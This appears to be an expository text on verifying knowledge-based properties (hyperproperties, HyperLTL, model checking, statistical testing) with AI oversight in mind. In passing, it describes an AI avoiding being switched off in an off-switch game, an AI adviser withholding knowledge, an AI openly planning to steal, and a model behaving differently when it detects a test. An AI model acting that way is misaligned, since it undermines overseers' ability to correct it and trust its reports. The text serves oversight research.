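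Their tentative solution, which doesn't depend on her noticing the manipulation, is to compare her conclusion with those she would have reached after watching other advertisements that seemed equally acceptable to her beforehand. If only one advertisement in a thousand would have led her to paperclips, we should distrust that result. But this test can go wrong. If most changes to the air would slowly drive people mad, the sanity of people who breathe ordinary air would look like a suspicious exception. The AI would have to recognise that people are adapted to ordinary air.

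Information is also of little use to a human who can't act on it. If SmartVault immediately reports that a robber has taken the diamond but the owner can't stop him, she loses the diamond even though she knows everything she was supposed to know.

More communication doesn't always give a human overseer more control, even if she can intervene. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) studies a human who can switch off an AI but doesn't know everything it knows. Although the two share goals and both act optimally, the AI sometimes avoids being switched off. Better communication never makes their shared outcome worse on average, but limited communication can make the AI defer to the human less often. For example, an AI might wait for the human's decision because she knows something it doesn't. Once she has told it, the AI may know enough to go ahead in a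 case where she would have stopped it.

The other case is an AI that doesn't hide its bad aims. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do. An AI could announce that it intends to steal the diamond, describe its plan in detail and answer every question truthfully. It would meet the disclosure condition and deceive nobody, but it wouldn't be aligned with the owner. Its openness protects her only if she can switch it off or move the diamond in time.

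## Can knowledge-based properties be checked in real systems?

To check whether Alice knows something, we have to consider runs that didn't happen. In the example of Bob's secret bit, whether Alice knows the bit in run a depends on whether the program has the bug, and we couldn't determine this even from a perfect recording of run a. We can show from a single run that Alice doesn't know a claim if the claim is false in that run, but we can't show that she knows a true one.

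In 2008, Clarkson and Schneider coined the word *hyperproperty* for requirements that relate several runs. An ordinary property, such as "the program never divides by zero", is true or false of each run, so we can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is true or false of a whole system, and is formally a set of sets of runs. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) point out that logics of knowledge define hyperproperties because they relate multiple possible worlds.

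### One condition in two languages

Let b mean "Bob's bit is 1", and let s be whatever Alice's screen shows. With the operator K, we can write the secrecy of Bob's bit as

G ( ¬K_Alice b ∧ ¬K_Alice ¬b ).

At every time in every run, Alice knows neither that the bit is 1 nor that it is 0.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced *HyperLTL*, which has no K but can name several runs at once. Here ∀π means "for every run π", ∃π means "for some run π", and a subscript shows which run a statement is about. The same condition becomes

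∀π ∀π′ ∃π″ G ( (b_π″ ↔ b_π) ∧ (s_π″ = s_π′) ).

So for any two runs, there is a third with the bit from the first and the screen from the second. If π is run c, where the bit is 1, and π′ is run a, where the screen shows 0, then π″ can be run d. The buggy program has no run d, and no other run fits, so the formula is false for that program.

The two formulas are equivalent if both bits can occur, the system has finitely many states, and every path through those states is a possible run. Without the last two assumptions, they can differ in the same way as synchronous secrecy and generalized noninterference, because the HyperLTL formula requires a run that matches Alice's screen forever.

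HyperLTL can also express a limit on how much a program leaks. Suppose the program is deterministic and all values of its secret input are equally likely. If no set of 2ⁿ + 1 runs has the same public inputs but a different public output for each run, the program leaks at most n bits, by a measure based on an attacker's single best guess. For n = 10, the formula needs a separate variable for each of 1,025 runs.

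### Is either language more expressive?

Two published results seem to contradict each other. Clarkson and colleagues prove that, assuming perfect recall, HyperLTL can express everything that can be written with K and the operators of linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which describe how a single run unfolds. In *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) compare two larger languages. *KCTL\** adds K to CTL\*, a logic that can also quantify over the ways a run might continue. *HyperCTL\** extends HyperLTL by allowing quantifiers anywhere in a formula. They prove that each language can express something the other can't, and their example of something HyperCTL\* can't express uses only K and LTL operators.

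In that example, the formula means that at some time after the start, Alice knows p is false. Because she sees only the time, p must be false at that time in every run. HyperCTL\* can easily express that p is false at some time in each run, but that time may differ between runs. A formula can refer to only a limited number of runs, which isn't enough to require the same time in all of them.

In the other direction, KCTL\* can't express that there are two runs such that p holds in the first up to some time, fails in the second at that time, and has the same value in both afterwards. K compares what Alice has observed so far in two runs, but the rest of the formula is then evaluated on only one of them.

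The results are consistent because they use different versions of HyperLTL. Clarkson and colleagues allow formulas to contain a proposition u that the system never mentions. Nothing in the system restricts u, so when we choose a run, we can also choose when u is true. We can then use one run, ρ, purely to mark a time:

∃ρ ∀π ( u_ρ is true at exactly one time, after the start, and p_π is false at that time ).

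Because we choose ρ first, the same time applies to every π. Clarkson and colleagues use extra propositions in a similar way to translate K. Bozzelli and colleagues leave out these propositions, but remark that the translation works with them.

They also propose a logic that contains both languages and adds operators for the past and a quantifier over all runs from the start. In this logic, K_Alice φ becomes "φ holds in every run that has looked the same to Alice up to now", a short translation that needs only two run variables. The logic can also express what several agents would know if they pooled their information, which the individual K operators can't.

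| Language | One time at which p is false in every run | Two runs that agree forever after some time |
|---|---|---|
| KCTL\* | yes | no |
| HyperCTL\* | no | yes |
| HyperLTL with extra propositions | yes | yes |
| Bozzelli and colleagues' combined logic | yes | yes |

### What can tools handle?

A *model checker* is a program that takes a description of a system and a formula, and checks whether the system satisfies the formula. For finite systems, this problem is decidable for all the languages in the table. The amount of computation needed depends mostly on how often the formula switches between ∀ and ∃. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the following results for HyperLTL.

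| Switches | Example | Memory needed, in terms of the size of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs | logarithmic |
| 1 | the HyperLTL formula for Bob's bit | polynomial |
| 2 | – | exponential |

Each further switch adds another exponential. The standard method builds an automaton that recognises the combinations of runs that satisfy the formula, then removes the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. At each switch, it builds a new automaton that accepts exactly what the previous one rejected, and this can be exponentially larger. Most security conditions need at most one switch.

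Clarkson and colleagues' prototype from 2014 handled systems with up to 10 states. Tools have improved since then, but the systems they check are still small. One example in *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) is a program that compares a secret three-bit PIN with another variable, the mask, which affects a public result. The condition is that for every run there is another with a different PIN and the same final result. It covers only runs in which every part of the program keeps getting a turn. If the mask can start at any value, it may equal the PIN at some point as it counts down, and the comparison then leaks the PIN. The checker finds a run with PIN 001 that ends with the result 010, which no other PIN produces. If the mask must start below the PIN, the two are never equal and the condition holds. The PIN has only eight possible values, but listing every state of these two versions gives 9,342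 and 3,381 states. OmegaHyper reduces the number of states by not listing the values of variables that never change or that vary freely.

Pacheco compared OmegaHyper with other tools on 120 benchmarks, on a laptop with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. OmegaHyper solved all but one of the problems that two earlier tools of the same kind could solve, and 22 that neither could. Other checkers, such as HyperQB and HyperLasso, examine runs of a system only up to a certain length. They often find short counterexamples in larger systems, but in general they can't prove that a condition holds.

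Another approach treats checking as a game. One player builds the runs introduced by ∀ step by step, and the other tries to build a matching run for ∃. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula is true. But the formula may be true even when the second player has no winning strategy, because that player must choose each step without seeing the first player's later moves. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) extends such games to formulas with any number of switches between ∀ and ∃. Beutner and Finkbeiner consider complete methods infeasible in practice for formulas with switches.

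MCMAS and MCK are model checkers that accept formulas with K directly. MCMAS computes what an agent knows from its current local state, so the modeller has to include anything the agent should remember in that state. MCK also supports perfect recall. Both need an explicit model of the system. So does the method in *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which systematically explores the system's states.

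### When an implementation removes runs

Model checkers usually work on a specification, which may leave some choices open. Suppose a specification allows a program to output either Bob's secret bit or a random bit. The output can then be 0 or 1 whatever Bob's bit is, so Alice can never rule out either value. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit satisfies this specification, but Alice learns the bit every time.

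The implementation is a *refinement* of the specification, meaning its runs are a subset of those the specification allows. Askarov and Myers mention that critics object to possibilistic security conditions because refinement can weaken them. A HyperLTL formula that uses only ∀ stays true when we remove runs, but one that also needs ∃ may become false, because the run we remove may be the one that protected the secret.

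A probabilistic definition of secrecy can reveal the risk earlier. If the program in this example outputs either the secret bit or a random bit with equal probability, its output matches the secret three quarters of the time. Probabilistic secrecy already fails, although Alice can't rule out either value of the secret.

Removing runs makes information sets smaller, so it can destroy secrecy but not Alice's knowledge of a fact such as "the product is faulty". Refinement can also break the disclosure condition, K_AI φ ⇒ F K_H φ, because the AI can gain knowledge that it doesn't disclose. Suppose a specification allows an AI adviser's instrument to give false alarms, and the adviser says nothing when the alarm sounds. The adviser never knows that a product is faulty, so it has nothing to disclose. If the actual instrument never gives false alarms, the adviser knows about a fault whenever the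 alarm sounds. It still says nothing, so the condition fails.

This problem arises in practice with language models. A model typically chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random according to computed probabilities. Unless the operator excludes unlikely words, almost any reply is possible whatever secret the model has been given. Possibilistic secrecy then holds trivially, even if the model nearly always reveals the secret when asked. For the same reason, a reader can hardly ever know anything, in the strict sense of K, from what the model writes. Setting the model to always pick the most probable word is a refinement, and it may remove secrecy without changing the model's weights.

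Refinement only removes runs, but retraining can also add them. A proof about the old model therefore applies to the new one only if the proof didn't rely on the weights. For example, if a hospital's software never gives the model any patient's records but Alice's, the model's replies to her can't reveal anyone else's, whatever its weights are. This guarantee still holds after retraining, as long as nobody trains the model on the other patients' records.

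Retraining can also make Alice's beliefs out of date. If the adviser used to mention every fault but now mentions only serious ones, its silence may mislead her.

### Learned systems

A large neural network has too many runs to model check by listing them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of length 100 to a single user message.

One alternative is to check a simpler approximation of the system. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a method that distills a neural policy into a decision tree, verifies the tree, and compares it with the network over 10,000 simulated episodes. The collision rate was 0.3% for the tree and 0.2% for the network. On the four properties compared, the tree and the network differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

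The guarantee is much weaker than this comparison suggests. If the tree and the network disagree on a fraction ε of decisions and an episode has H steps, the network's failure rate can exceed the tree's by up to Hε. With 99% agreement and 100 steps, Hε is 1, so the bound is useless. Knowledge-based properties are even harder to guarantee, because adding or removing one rare run can change what an observer knows.

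*HypRL* (2025) presents a reinforcement learning method for finding policies meant to satisfy a hyperproperty. In one task, a treasure collector gathers as much as possible, and the driver must have a safe route out before time runs out, no matter how the collector does it. The method doesn't prove that the trained policies always meet the requirement. Researchers are also developing ways to prove properties of neural networks themselves. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers properties of single runs for agents with memory, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) covers relations between runs. The distillation and HypRL experiments use small simulated tasks and are far from proving what a person knows after talking to a language model.

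### What testing can establish

For large models, we mostly have to rely on testing. Suppose a company claims that whenever its adviser says "fine", Alice knows that the product is fine. Testers can refute this by finding one faulty product that the adviser calls "fine", but they can't prove it with any number of correct reports, because the next one might be wrong.

Correct reports can still give an upper bound on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose we check 3,000 independent cases in which it said "fine" and find no faulty products. If its error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1%. To lower this bound to one in a million, we would need about 3 million such cases. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) is recent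 work on statistical methods for more complicated conditions.

The limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. It may not hold for new products, for customers who phrase their questions differently, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Three thousand slight variations on one question would not be independent cases.

An average can also hide the cases that matter to a particular person. Suppose one "fine" report in 2,000 concerns a brand whose products are all faulty. The test has about a 22% chance of missing this brand entirely. But a customer buying that brand can see its name, so her information set contains only cases where the report is wrong. To test what she knows, we need cases that match everything she sees, and in a long conversation there may be no second case that matches.

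For secrecy, by contrast, finding another run that looks the same to Alice but has a different secret proves that she can't rule that secret out. Failing to find one doesn't prove that she can, because such a run may still exist. So when a condition combines ∀ and ∃, as the HyperLTL formula for Bob's bit does, a finite sample may be unable to prove or refute it.

Developers can keep testing after a system is in use. For conditions that use only ∀, a monitor can store earlier sessions and compare each new one with them. It can, for example, find two users who gave the same public inputs but received different outputs. Finkbeiner describes data structures that speed this up. Without them, a million sessions would require about 500 billion pairwise comparisons.

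### Testing the model of the human

All of these tests assume that we know what the human has learned from the message. If a product is fine whenever the adviser says so, Alice's information set contains only fine products. But she may not have read the message, or may have misunderstood or disbelieved it, and testing the adviser more thoroughly won't reveal this.

Developers therefore need to validate their model of the human separately. They could have people use the real system, ask them what they now believe about the product, and compare their answers with the model's predictions. The people and conversations should be ones that the developers didn't use to build the model. A simulated listener can't replace real people here, because it needs the same validation.

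Tests with people are slow and expensive, so the number of people tested will often limit what we can claim. Suppose 3,000 checks of the adviser turn up no errors, and 30 people all understand its reports correctly. With 95% confidence, the adviser's error rate is at most about 0.1%, but the proportion of people who misunderstand it could be as high as 9.5%, no matter how many more reports we check.
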